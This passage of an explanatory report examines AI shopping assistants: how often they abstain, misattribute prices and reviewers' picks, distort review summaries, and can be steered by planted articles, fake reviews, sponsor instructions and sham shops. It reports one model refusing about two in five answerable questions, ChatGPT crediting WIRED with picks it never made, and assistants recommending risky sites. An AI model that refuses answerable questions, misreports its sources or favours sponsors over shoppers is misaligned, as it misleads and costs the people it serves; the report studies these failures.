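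The best current models show that the trade-off can be less severe. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images and always allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. That answer was correct in 36 runs. The table compares those runs with runs on questions that the models could settle by calculation and on questions that required recognising what an image showed.

| Model | Rightly abstained | Wrongly abstained, calculation | Wrongly abstained, recognition |
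|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 0.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 41.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 almost always abstained when the evidence was insufficient, and seldom did otherwise. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained needlessly, but it answered 31 of the 36 times when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-6 Luna erred the other way, refusing about two in five questions it could have answered. These models had an explicit reminder that "insufficient evidence" was an acceptable answer. A shopper who asks what Pennerly costs is unlikely to give one.

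## Why are recommendations and figures credited to the wrong source?

AI assistants usually link to a source when they give a price or a recommendation, but sometimes the linked page doesn't exist or doesn't contain the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews, the written answers above Google's ordinary search results. Other tests of AI Overviews produced much higher figures. None of them focused on shopping, where similar product names and changing prices create more chances for error.

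### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose an assistant tells a shopper that a magazine chose the Tarn 2, our invented headphones, as the best pair for travel, and that they cost $249. The links beside these claims could fail in four ways:

| Failure | What the shopper finds | How it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| The page doesn't exist | An error message | The model composes a plausible address, or the website removes the page |
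| The page lacks the claim | A headphone guide that doesn't mention the Tarn 2 | The model takes the claim from another page or from memory, then cites a page on the same subject |
| The claim concerns another product | A guide that calls the Tarn 2 Lite best for travel | The model attaches a verdict or price to the wrong name |
| The page repeats a claim from elsewhere | A deals blog that copied $249 from the maker's site | The search returns the copy instead of the original |

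A cited page may be real even if its link no longer works. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that Gemini sends some of its links through a redirect service, and that these links can expire. When one does, the website's name in the link's title may be the only clue to where the claim came from.

Products are especially easy to confuse in buying guides, which may list a dozen pairs of headphones, each with a price and a verdict. If the assistant receives an extract that begins just below a product's name, it has to guess which pair "best for travel, $149" describes. Consumer Reports saw similar mix-ups when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about cars. All three produced impressive comparison charts that confused the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of SUVs, including one that its maker had recently redesigned. ChatGPT also recommended a 2026 Cadillac XT6, although Cadillac had dropped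 that model from the US market in 2025.

Copied claims are harder to notice because the linked page does contain the figure. If three blogs have copied the maker's price, an answer that links to all three seems to have three independent sources but has only one. Some of the copies may be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found AI-generated pages among the citations of four AI search engines, and *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) gives their share as about 16% of the cited sources. The questions in that audit were about politics, health and the environment, so the share for products could be quite different.

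### Why a model cites a page it didn't use

Assistants read from many more pages than they cite. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini 117 real product questions, three times each (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). When the researchers used OpenAI's API instead of the ordinary interface, ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. The model therefore has to select which page to cite for each part of its answer.

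van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see how it makes this choice. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The model had instructions to cite a document only if it had used it. The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other and watched which parts made a citation appear or disappear.

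One strong influence was whether the name "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of its answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although the researchers had expected it to be. If shopping assistants work similarly, they could cite a page because it mentions the Tarn 2, even though the price came from somewhere else.

Van Dort and Heuss therefore distinguish a correct citation, where the page supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the page to make the claim. If an assistant gives a price of $249 from its training data and links to a shop that happens to charge $249, the citation is correct but not faithful. This does the shopper no harm while the price is still right, but if the shop raises it to $279, an assistant answering the same way will still give $249 and link to the shop.

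Citing is harder when an answer depends on several documents. In a second test, with 6,808 questions of this kind, the model gave the right answer 55% of the time but cited exactly the right documents only 0.1% of the time. The scoring was harsh because it rejected citations in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1". Commercial assistants use much larger models and may attach links by other methods, so they surely do better than 0.1%. But the test shows that a model can be far better at answering questions than at identifying its sources.

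Even if every citation is accurate, the layout can hide which source supports which claim. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that links in ChatGPT's ordinary interface apply to the whole answer, so a shopper who sees a price, a rating and three links may have to open all three. Gemini attaches links to particular passages, but those passages made up less than 39% of the text in half of its answers. Asking again may not help to trace a figure either, because ChatGPT kept bringing in new sources. It showed an average of 3.3 different pages after one request and 7.7 after three.

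### What ChatGPT credited to WIRED's reviewers

In the spring of 2026, a writer at WIRED, an American technology magazine that tests products, asked ChatGPT which televisions, headphones and laptops WIRED's reviewers recommended. All the answers were wrong, according to AI Directory. The details below come from LLMBase's *ChatGPT Product Recommendations Test Shows Consistent Accuracy Problems* (2026):

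| Product | What ChatGPT credited to WIRED | What WIRED had recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Television | The LG QNED Evo Mini-LED, as the top choice | The TCL QM6K; the LG wasn't among its recommendations |
| Headphones | Apple's AirPods Max 2, for people who use other Apple devices | Not the AirPods Max 2, which its reviewers hadn't yet tested |
| Laptop | An older MacBook Air, as the top choice | A different model, listed on the page that ChatGPT linked to |

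ChatGPT made these errors even though the writer had asked for only what the reviewers had tested and recommended. For televisions, ChatGPT linked to the right buying guide but then named a television that the guide didn't recommend, so the search didn't cause that error.

WIRED may have recommended the older MacBook Air in an earlier version of its guide, and ChatGPT may have repeated that from a stored copy or from its training. No earlier guide could have contained WIRED's verdict on the headphones, though, because Apple had only just announced them. ChatGPT probably attached WIRED's name to news about the headphones or to another publication's opinion.

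When the writer pointed out the errors, ChatGPT replied that it had "replaced" the actual television with a more generic one from a "similar category". It also said it had been "overconfidently filling in" rankings without checking them against the source. These replies describe the errors well but are poor evidence of their cause because, as van Dort and Heuss point out, earlier research found that a model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced it. ChatGPT could have written the same explanation just by comparing its answer with WIRED's guide.

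Three kinds of product are too few to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI has since replaced its models. WIRED also has a financial interest, because reviewers' websites earn commission when readers buy through their links, and a recommendation inside a chat usually bypasses those links. But anyone could easily confirm the television and laptop errors by comparing the answers with the guides.

AI Directory fairly points out that the test measured whether assistants repeat a magazine's exact choices, which is a different task from helping someone shop. The LG may be a good television, but a shopper who asks for WIRED's choice wants the judgment of people who have used the product, and nobody at WIRED had used the AirPods Max 2.

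The opposite error, giving reviewers too little credit, may be more common. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that when ChatGPT recommended a product, it expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", 79% of the time. More than half of the websites it displayed were review sites or other editorial sites. Some of the picks ChatGPT presented as its own therefore probably came from those sites, though the study didn't trace individual recommendations to their sources.

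### How often do cited pages support the claims?

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the best-known early test of how AI search tools credit news. It gave eight tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Google's ordinary search found every original article within its first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review that March, reported that the AI tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 questions. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and xAI's Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time.

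The answers contained most of the failures described above. DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Grok 3 linked to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers. Several tools linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the originals, and Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's home page. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

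These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the companies have replaced all the models and invented links seem to be much rarer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were invented. This isn't directly comparable with the Tow Center's test, because the users asked about all sorts of subjects. The assistants in *AgenticShop* had far more bad links when they had to find particular products.

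With most links now leading somewhere, the more useful question is whether the page supports the claim. Xu and colleagues have the strongest evidence. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. An AI model split each overview into single claims, 98,020 in all, and compared them with the full text of the cited pages:

| Result | Share of claims |
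|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The model was told to look for swapped values. If an overview listed one product's price as another's, the claim counted as contradicted even if both prices appeared on the page. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked, which is unusually good for this kind of test.

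The 11% could still be too high. The researchers didn't collect pages from YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, and many of the doubtful claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of those claims, the share without support would fall to 5.3%. But the test was lenient in accepting a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page.

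About 11% of claims were unsupported, but an overview contains 13 claims on average, and about 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. If the errors were independent, that figure would be 78% (1 − 0.89^13), so they must be concentrated in certain overviews. Because each answer contains many statements, error rates look much worse for whole answers than for single statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven models in which sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

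The other tests of AI Overviews are less favourable to Google. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions in September and estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements with citations, whereas Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of health claims. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, which averaged 44 words in the September test but were mostly a few words long in Xu and colleagues' spring test. Agnoli and colleagues' checking software was also stricter than human readers. They adjusted the 57% for this, but had only 100 human verdicts to work from.

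The start-up Oumi, which made that software, ran its own test of Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, using short factual questions from a standard set called SimpleQA, according to Search Engine Land. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

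The newer model may recall more facts from its training and add links that don't fully support them, which could explain why its answers became more accurate while their sources supported them less. Relying on training works for SimpleQA, whose answers seldom change, but it would work badly for prices.

Amani and colleagues found that the link directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the assistant and the setting. For many other claims, the support was on a page that the answer cited elsewhere, or on one that the assistant had found but never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the assistant had found. These claims were the least accurate, scoring 2.84 out of 5 for ChatGPT, against 3.47 for claims supported by the link beside them and 3.33 for those supported only by an uncited page. A misplaced link is therefore a much weaker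 sign of a wrong figure than the lack of any supporting source.

Agnoli and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. But they compared whole answers, so an answer with one invented claim and nine good ones would hardly have stood out.

### From news to products

AI assistants probably credit the wrong source for product information in much the same way as for news, since the model merges extracts and attaches links in both cases. Copies are a problem for both too. Yahoo News republishes newspaper articles, and deals sites and marketplaces republish product descriptions and prices. A copied article usually keeps its wording, but a copied price can go out of date or include a markup, as Target's prices did on Instacart.

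The error rates for news excerpts don't apply to shopping answers, because a news excerpt has one original publisher, whereas dozens of shops may correctly list the Tarn 2 at $249. An assistant that cites the wrong shop could still give the right price. But shopping answers often compare several similar products, which gives the model more chances to swap their figures.

Prices are also harder to check later. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported only 48% of claims about climate, mainly because many of the searches were for weather forecasts. The temperatures had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages, so accurate claims looked unsupported. The same would happen with a price that changes within hours. WIRED's recommendations change far less often, so a mismatch with them is better evidence of misattribution.

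There is little direct evidence on shopping. Only 23 of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were about shopping. The cited pages supported about 86% of the claims in these overviews, excluding a search for "costco finds", which the researchers left out because the products on offer change so quickly. That is slightly below the overall figure of 89%, but 23 overviews are too few to show a real difference.

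### What a link adds

People tend to trust an answer more when it cites a respected source. A BBC report quoted by CJR found that this happens with brands such as the BBC even when the answer is wrong. A shopper who sees WIRED's name beside the AirPods Max 2 may likewise assume that someone at WIRED has tried them.

Suppose that 85% of an assistant's prices are right and that it attaches a link to every price. A price with a link then still has an 85% chance of being right. Suppose also that the linked page contains the figure for 95% of the right prices but only 30% of the wrong ones, for instance because some links lead to old articles. A shopper who finds the figure on the page can then be about 95% sure of it. If the figure isn't there, the chance that it is right falls to about 29%. The 95% and 30% are invented, but whenever an assistant attaches links to right and wrong prices alike,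 shoppers have to check the linked page to learn anything from the link.

Some of the assistants' links in *AgenticShop* led to lists of search results, which are much less useful than links to the shop. The results may have changed since the assistant saw them, and they may differ by location. The list may also show the Tarn 2 from several sellers, next to the Tarn 2 Lite and refurbished pairs. With so many prices on one page, the shopper has a good chance of finding $249 somewhere, even if the assistant got the figure from another source or made it up.

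Even a genuine match confirms only a stored copy of the price, so the shopper still has to open the seller's page. If the answer doesn't name a seller, the shopper can't tell which page to open.

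## What is lost when an assistant condenses ratings and reviews?

Condensing ratings and reviews loses information even when the assistant makes no mistake. An average of 4.3 stars doesn't show how many people rated the product or how much they disagreed. A written summary can change the tone of what buyers wrote, and experiments suggest that this affects what people want to buy, although those experiments used strongly slanted summaries.

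EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* cites a 2026 survey by Envision Horizons in which 26.2% of US consumers named the star rating as the most important factor in choosing a product. Only price was named by more. Of those who shop with AI, 37.7% use it to summarise reviews.

We found no test of how accurately AI assistants quote star ratings. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) checks the numbers in shopping software's answers, but only those for price, stock and the basket total. Error rates for prices are a poor guide to error rates for ratings, because ratings change more slowly than prices and the same product can have a different rating on every site.

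### What a star rating measures

Ratings are high almost everywhere. Schoenmüller, Netzer and Stahl studied 130 million ratings on the largest online platforms and found that products and services average four or five stars, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) gives an average of 4.20 for a sample of 120 Amazon products. A chart of these ratings looks like the letter J, with a small peak at one star, few in the middle and a tall peak at five. A rating of 4.3 is therefore ordinary, though it may sound excellent.

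One likely reason for the J shape is that people with strong feelings are more willing to write a review. Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle, and 300 would give it five stars, 600 four stars and 100 one star. The average across all buyers is 4.0. If one in 10 of the five-star buyers writes a review, along with one in 50 of the four-star buyers and one in 20 of the one-star buyers, the kettle gets 47 reviews with an average of 4.3.

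The site also influences the score. Horizons reports that the first review affects the next one. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes seven experiments in which people's overall ratings depended on whether the site asked for only an overall score or also for separate scores, such as for a restaurant's food and service. Giving newer reviews more weight and pooling reviews of different colours or sizes change the score too. Some shops also display reviews that buyers wrote on the maker's website, so two sites with the same high rating may be showing the same reviews.

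User ratings are a weak guide to how well products do in expert tests. In *Navigating by the stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products in its own laboratories. According to the researchers' university (CU Boulder, 2016), the product with the higher user rating in a pair performed better only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

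If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, 57% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one (0.5 + arcsin(0.22)/π ≈ 0.57). Differences in user ratings would then account for about 5% of the differences in test scores.

Buyers and laboratories can judge different things. A pair of headphones may measure well and still hurt the wearer's ears, and a buyer's rating would reflect that. This is less likely to explain the disagreement here, because the researchers chose categories in which people largely agree on what makes one product better than another. User ratings also did not predict resale prices, although products that last longer should keep more of their value. Ratings were higher for more expensive products, so they may partly reflect price. The comparison is ten years old, and platforms have since changed how they calculate ratings,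 so 57% may not be the right figure today.

### Combining ratings from several sites

Suppose a coffee grinder has 4.8 stars from 12 reviews on one site and 4.3 stars from 8,000 reviews on another. A shopper asks an assistant how well rated it is. There are at least three ways to reduce the two ratings to one:

| Method | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the two sites | 4.55 | Each of the 12 reviewers counts as much as 667 reviewers on the other site |
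| Average weighted by number of reviews | 4.30 | The smaller site has almost no influence, even if its reviews are newer or more careful |
| Best score | 4.8 | The 8,000 less favourable reviews |

The simple average, 4.55, is the hardest to defend because neither site's buyers gave the grinder that rating. The weighted average is better if both groups of buyers rated the same version on the same scale. If the maker fixed a fault last month and the 12 reviews are all from this month, the 4.8 may be more useful.

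The highest score is the most misleading, because small samples can produce extreme averages and chance alone can explain the 4.8. Suppose that 65% of all buyers would give the grinder five stars, 17% four, 7% three, 5% two and 6% one, which averages 4.3. Twelve randomly chosen buyers would still give it an average of 4.8 or more about one time in ten. If an assistant compared ten equally good grinders with 12 reviews each, at least one would average 4.8 or more about two times in three, and the assistant would often recommend a grinder whose top rating was due to chance.

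Statisticians deal with this by adding some imaginary reviews with an average rating to every product before comparing them. With 50 imaginary reviews at 4.2 stars, the 4.8 becomes 4.32 and the 4.3 stays at 4.30, so the two ratings are nearly equal. The number 50 is a judgment call. A higher number reduces the effect of luck but makes it harder for a good new product to stand out.

Even a correct average from thousands of reviews doesn't show how much buyers disagreed. A product gets 4.3 stars if 70% of buyers give it four stars and the rest give it five. It also gets 4.3 if 82.5% give it five and 17.5% give it one, perhaps because one in six breaks within a week. A shopper would probably want to know which of these is the case.

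OpenAI doesn't verify the ratings that ChatGPT shows, and its help page doesn't explain which rating appears when sites disagree. The safest short answer about the grinder would give both ratings, each with its site and number of reviews.

### Do language models change the tone of reviews?

The most detailed test of single reviews is in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), by Alessa, Somane and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California San Diego. They had language models summarise 1,000 long Amazon electronics reviews, one at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each review and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and from the researchers' later replies to peer reviewers, which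 give only totals for the last two models.

| Model | Tone changed | Became neutral | Became positive | Became negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 9.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 28.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | – | – | – |

The average for the six models is about 22%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives 26.5% for reviews, but that figure is the published average for reviews and news interviews combined.

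Most of the changes made the text more neutral, removing some of the enthusiasm from positive reviews and some of the anger from negative ones. Only about 4% of the summaries were positive when the review was not, so the results don't suggest that language models generally make reviews sound better.

The true rates of changed tone are probably lower for the models at the bottom of the range. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against buyers' star ratings for 500 reviews, and it was right for 92% of them. If it mislabelled 8% of the reviews and, independently, 8% of the summaries, it would report a changed tone in about 15% of cases even if the tone never changed (1 − 0.92²). Its mistakes about a review and its summary are unlikely to be independent, so some of the changes are surely real.

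One example shows how hard it is to judge whether models summarise reviews worse than people do. A buyer liked a Samsung tablet's apps, speed and weight but was returning it because 8 GB of storage was too little. GPT-3.5's summary kept the apps and the complaints but left out the speed and weight. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review's sentiment neutral and the summary's negative. But the buyer was returning the tablet, so a human editor might have written much the same summary. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison. The researchers replied that humans couldn't summarise reviews on such a scale, which is true but doesn't settle whether the models are worse.

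The summaries also drew more on the beginning of a review. Between 5% and 8% of the summaries by the first four models were clearly closer to the first third of the review than to the middle, as were about 20% of Qwen's and about 24% of Gemma's. This could matter when a buyer's review starts with praise and reports a fault further down. All six models are now old and most are small, although Gemma, the largest open model in the test, did no better than the small Llama models.

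*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 guest reviews and found that the summaries were more positive. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, and reached about 0.45 for poorly rated hotels.

Some of this gap may come from the measuring tool, a program called VADER. It adds up the scores of the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total, s, to s/√(s² + 15). A short review with two positive words worth 2 points each gets 4/√31, or 0.72. A longer summary with five such words gets 10/√115, or 0.93, even though it is no more enthusiastic. The result for poor hotels is harder to explain this way, because a longer text that was mainly critical would score lower. The comparison is worth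 repeating with human readers.

Summaries of many reviews can also lose rare complaints. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how Amazon makes its summaries. Software finds the topics that reviewers mention most often and determines whether the reviews that mention each topic are positive or negative about it. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the common topics have no influence on the summary, whereas every review counts towards a star rating. The method favours reviews that resemble one another, as fake ones often do.

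The Tarn 2, our invented headphones, has 2,140 reviews on the maker's site. If 900 reviewers mention comfort, 700 mention sound and 20 say the headphones have been losing their connection since the September update, a summary built this way would cover comfort and sound. Every sentence in it could be accurate, but the shopper would still miss the most important current problem.

*Less Is More?* (2025) defines a summary as fair if its ratio of positive to negative points matches the ratio in the reviews. The Tarn 2 summary might pass this test, because the test measures balance, not how serious each complaint is.

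### Do readers choose differently?

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a changed tone affects what people buy. Seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries chose to buy in about 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The published paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The researchers tested only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, which happened about 4% of the time in their data. If each such summary raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries would be about 1.3 points, before allowing for summaries that made products sound worse. The purchases were also hypothetical.

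No direct repeat of this experiment has turned up. The closest is *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 278 people in the United States. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. For each product, they saw its description, then either an AI summary or four buyers' reviews, and then the other, giving their opinion on a five-point scale at each step. The researchers rewrote Amazon's real summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each.

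Both kinds of summary moved opinions in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. These are the average changes, in points, that follow from the researchers' statistical model:

| When people saw the summary | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| After the reviews | 0.62 | 0.16 |

A negative summary that came first therefore had about nine times the effect of a positive one that came last. Some participants may already have liked the product from its description, leaving less room for a positive summary to raise their opinion.

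When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved opinions roughly twice as far as the summary did. This is reassuring for shoppers who read both, but Amazon puts its summary above the reviews, where it has the most influence, and someone who asks a chatbot may never open the reviews.

People also underestimated how much the summary influenced them. It changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. Shoppers who say they ignore AI summaries may therefore still be influenced by them.

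Wang and colleagues slanted the summaries themselves, so they didn't test whether models do this. Real summaries are usually more measured. Their experiment and the San Diego one make it likely that a strongly slanted summary changes choices, but neither measures how much the average summary changes them.

### Labels such as "Budget-friendly"

The shortest summaries are the labels ChatGPT writes for some product pictures, such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". OpenAI says these labels may not reflect all available market data.

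The label "Budget-friendly" may only reflect praise for good value, and "Most popular" is even vaguer. It could mean the most sales, the most reviews or the most mentions in buying guides, and different products can lead on each measure. A kettle that has been on sale for six years will usually have more reviews than one that came out in spring, even if the newer one now sells better. Unlike a star rating, the label comes with no scale or number of reviews that a shopper could check.

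Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT called a product the best, overall or in its category, in 73% of the answers that recommended products. Google's AI Overviews did so in 48% and Gemini in 43%. The researchers asked each question three times. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the assistant, some answers called a product the best and others did not.

The products changed too. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only about 18% of their products on average, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Several products can deserve a recommendation, so this doesn't make the answers wrong, but calling a product "best" means little if the choice depends on when the shopper asks.

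### What summaries make possible

Without a summary, shoppers seldom read every review carefully. A reporter for Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions* (2023) wanted to get rid of ants and found that the two leading products on Amazon had more than 100,000 reviews. Reading them all at 15 seconds each would take over 400 hours. Anastasiya Ghosh, a marketing professor at the University of Arizona, told the programme that summaries could be very helpful and that people tend to choose the products with the most reviews, whatever the rating.

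A summary of all the reviews can also reveal problems that a hurried reader would miss. If 10% of reviewers report a fault, someone who reads four reviews at random has a 66% chance of missing it (0.9⁴). Among 8,000 reviews there would be 800 complaints, enough for software to recognise a common topic. A fault that only 1% report might not appear in the summary, but someone who read ten reviews would also miss it about 90% of the time.

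*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment with real bookings on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries raised the share of users who booked, and users spent less time on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. The summaries may have helped people compare hotels, or they may have made the hotels more attractive than the reviews did. A higher booking rate doesn't show which of these happened, or whether guests were happier with the hotels they chose.

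These advantages depend on how many reviews the software receives. Amazon and TripAdvisor can draw on every review on their own sites. A chatbot that searches the web may receive only the handful that a shop displays on the first page, or a magazine's description of what buyers think. OpenAI says ChatGPT's summaries come from reviews on public websites but doesn't say how many, so a sentence such as "users like the battery life" could be based on 8,000 reviews or three.

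## Can sellers, advertisers and fraudsters shape the answer?

Sellers, advertisers and fraudsters can shape the answer. An assistant can repeat a page accurately and still mislead the shopper if somebody wrote the page to mislead. In a test of three assistants in September 2026, about 9% of answers included a risky website, and more than half of those answers recommended it as a place to shop. Advertising could also influence answers. In another 2026 study, most models given a mild instruction to favour sponsors recommended a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

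Comparing an answer with its source doesn't catch this kind of error. Suppose a fraudulent shop lists the Tarn 2, our invented headphones, at $79, and an assistant quotes that price with a link to the shop. The answer matches its source, but a shopper who pays the $79 may receive a counterfeit or nothing.

### Fake reviews and planted articles

Fake reviews affect a rating most when the product has few genuine ones. If a kettle has 40 genuine reviews averaging 3.9 stars, 20 fake five-star reviews raise its rating to 4.3. The same 20 would hardly change a rating based on thousands of reviews, but they could still affect a written summary, because summaries tend to give more weight to reviews that resemble one another.

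With AI, fake reviews sound more authentic and are easier to produce in large numbers, according to Twin Cities PBS, an American public television station. Assistants also seem to rely more on reviews as a shopper gets closer to buying. Seer Interactive's *The Signal* (2026) reports that, across more than 800,000 AI answers, review sites made up 3% of the citations when people were first exploring a subject and 23.5% when they were nearer a decision. Seer, a marketing agency, did the research with the review site Trustpilot, which benefits from the finding.

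Ratings may also be the most effective way to influence AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common sales tactics on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence people. Crossed-out prices and low-stock warnings had inconsistent or negative effects. A dishonest seller may therefore gain more from fake ratings than from a fake discount.

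False information can also come from articles. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a fake investigation of a brand, published on Medium, where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google AI Mode repeated its false details, such as the founder's name, instead of using the brand's official page. Another model never repeated them, but it never used the official page either.

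In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in 100% of test runs in the worst case, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Fractl and Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, both gain if brands worry about what AI systems tell people.

These experiments probably overstate the danger for well-known products. A false article about a popular vacuum cleaner competes with hundreds of genuine reviews, whereas one about an obscure brand has few other pages to compete with. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater, but hardly any other pages would have dealt with that question either.

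### Sham shops

A sham shop can undercut every honest one because it doesn't have to supply the goods. If a shopper asks where a product is cheapest, an AI assistant that doesn't also check the seller may recommend the sham shop.

In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, written for the security company F-Secure, Squire describes a typical case. An advertisement in a popular news app showed a green sweater and offered 70% off the stock of an elderly craftswoman who was supposedly retiring. The boutique was fake, but it got past both the app's publisher and AI shopping tools.

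People could once spot fake online shops by their bad grammar or missing contact details. A fraud expert told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that AI "takes every red flag out of the equation". CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that shopping agents often can't distinguish the copies from the originals.

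Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, has run the largest test of the problem. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset: where to buy the brand, whether it shipped abroad and which regional websites it had. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site.

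Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or 9% overall. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports how the answers treated those sites. The last column multiplies each treatment's share by the 9% overall rate to give its share of all answers.

| Treatment of the risky site | Share of answers with a risky site | Share of all answers |
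|---|---|---|
| Recommended as a place to shop | 57% | About 5% |
| Included without comment | 34% | About 3% |
| Warned against | 9% | Under 1% |

ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings, and Gemini and Perplexity warned shoppers in only about 3% of their answers with a risky site. Gemini was the least likely to show a risky site, but shoppers who saw one there could rarely count on a warning.

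Podqi counted abandoned web addresses as "risky", along with shops that impersonated a brand and sellers of suspected counterfeits. An abandoned address may be harmless now, but a fraudster could buy it and receive the shoppers that assistants send there. Podqi has an interest in defining "risky" broadly because its business depends on brands worrying about such sites.

Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional websites and international delivery, at 16%. Some answers invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

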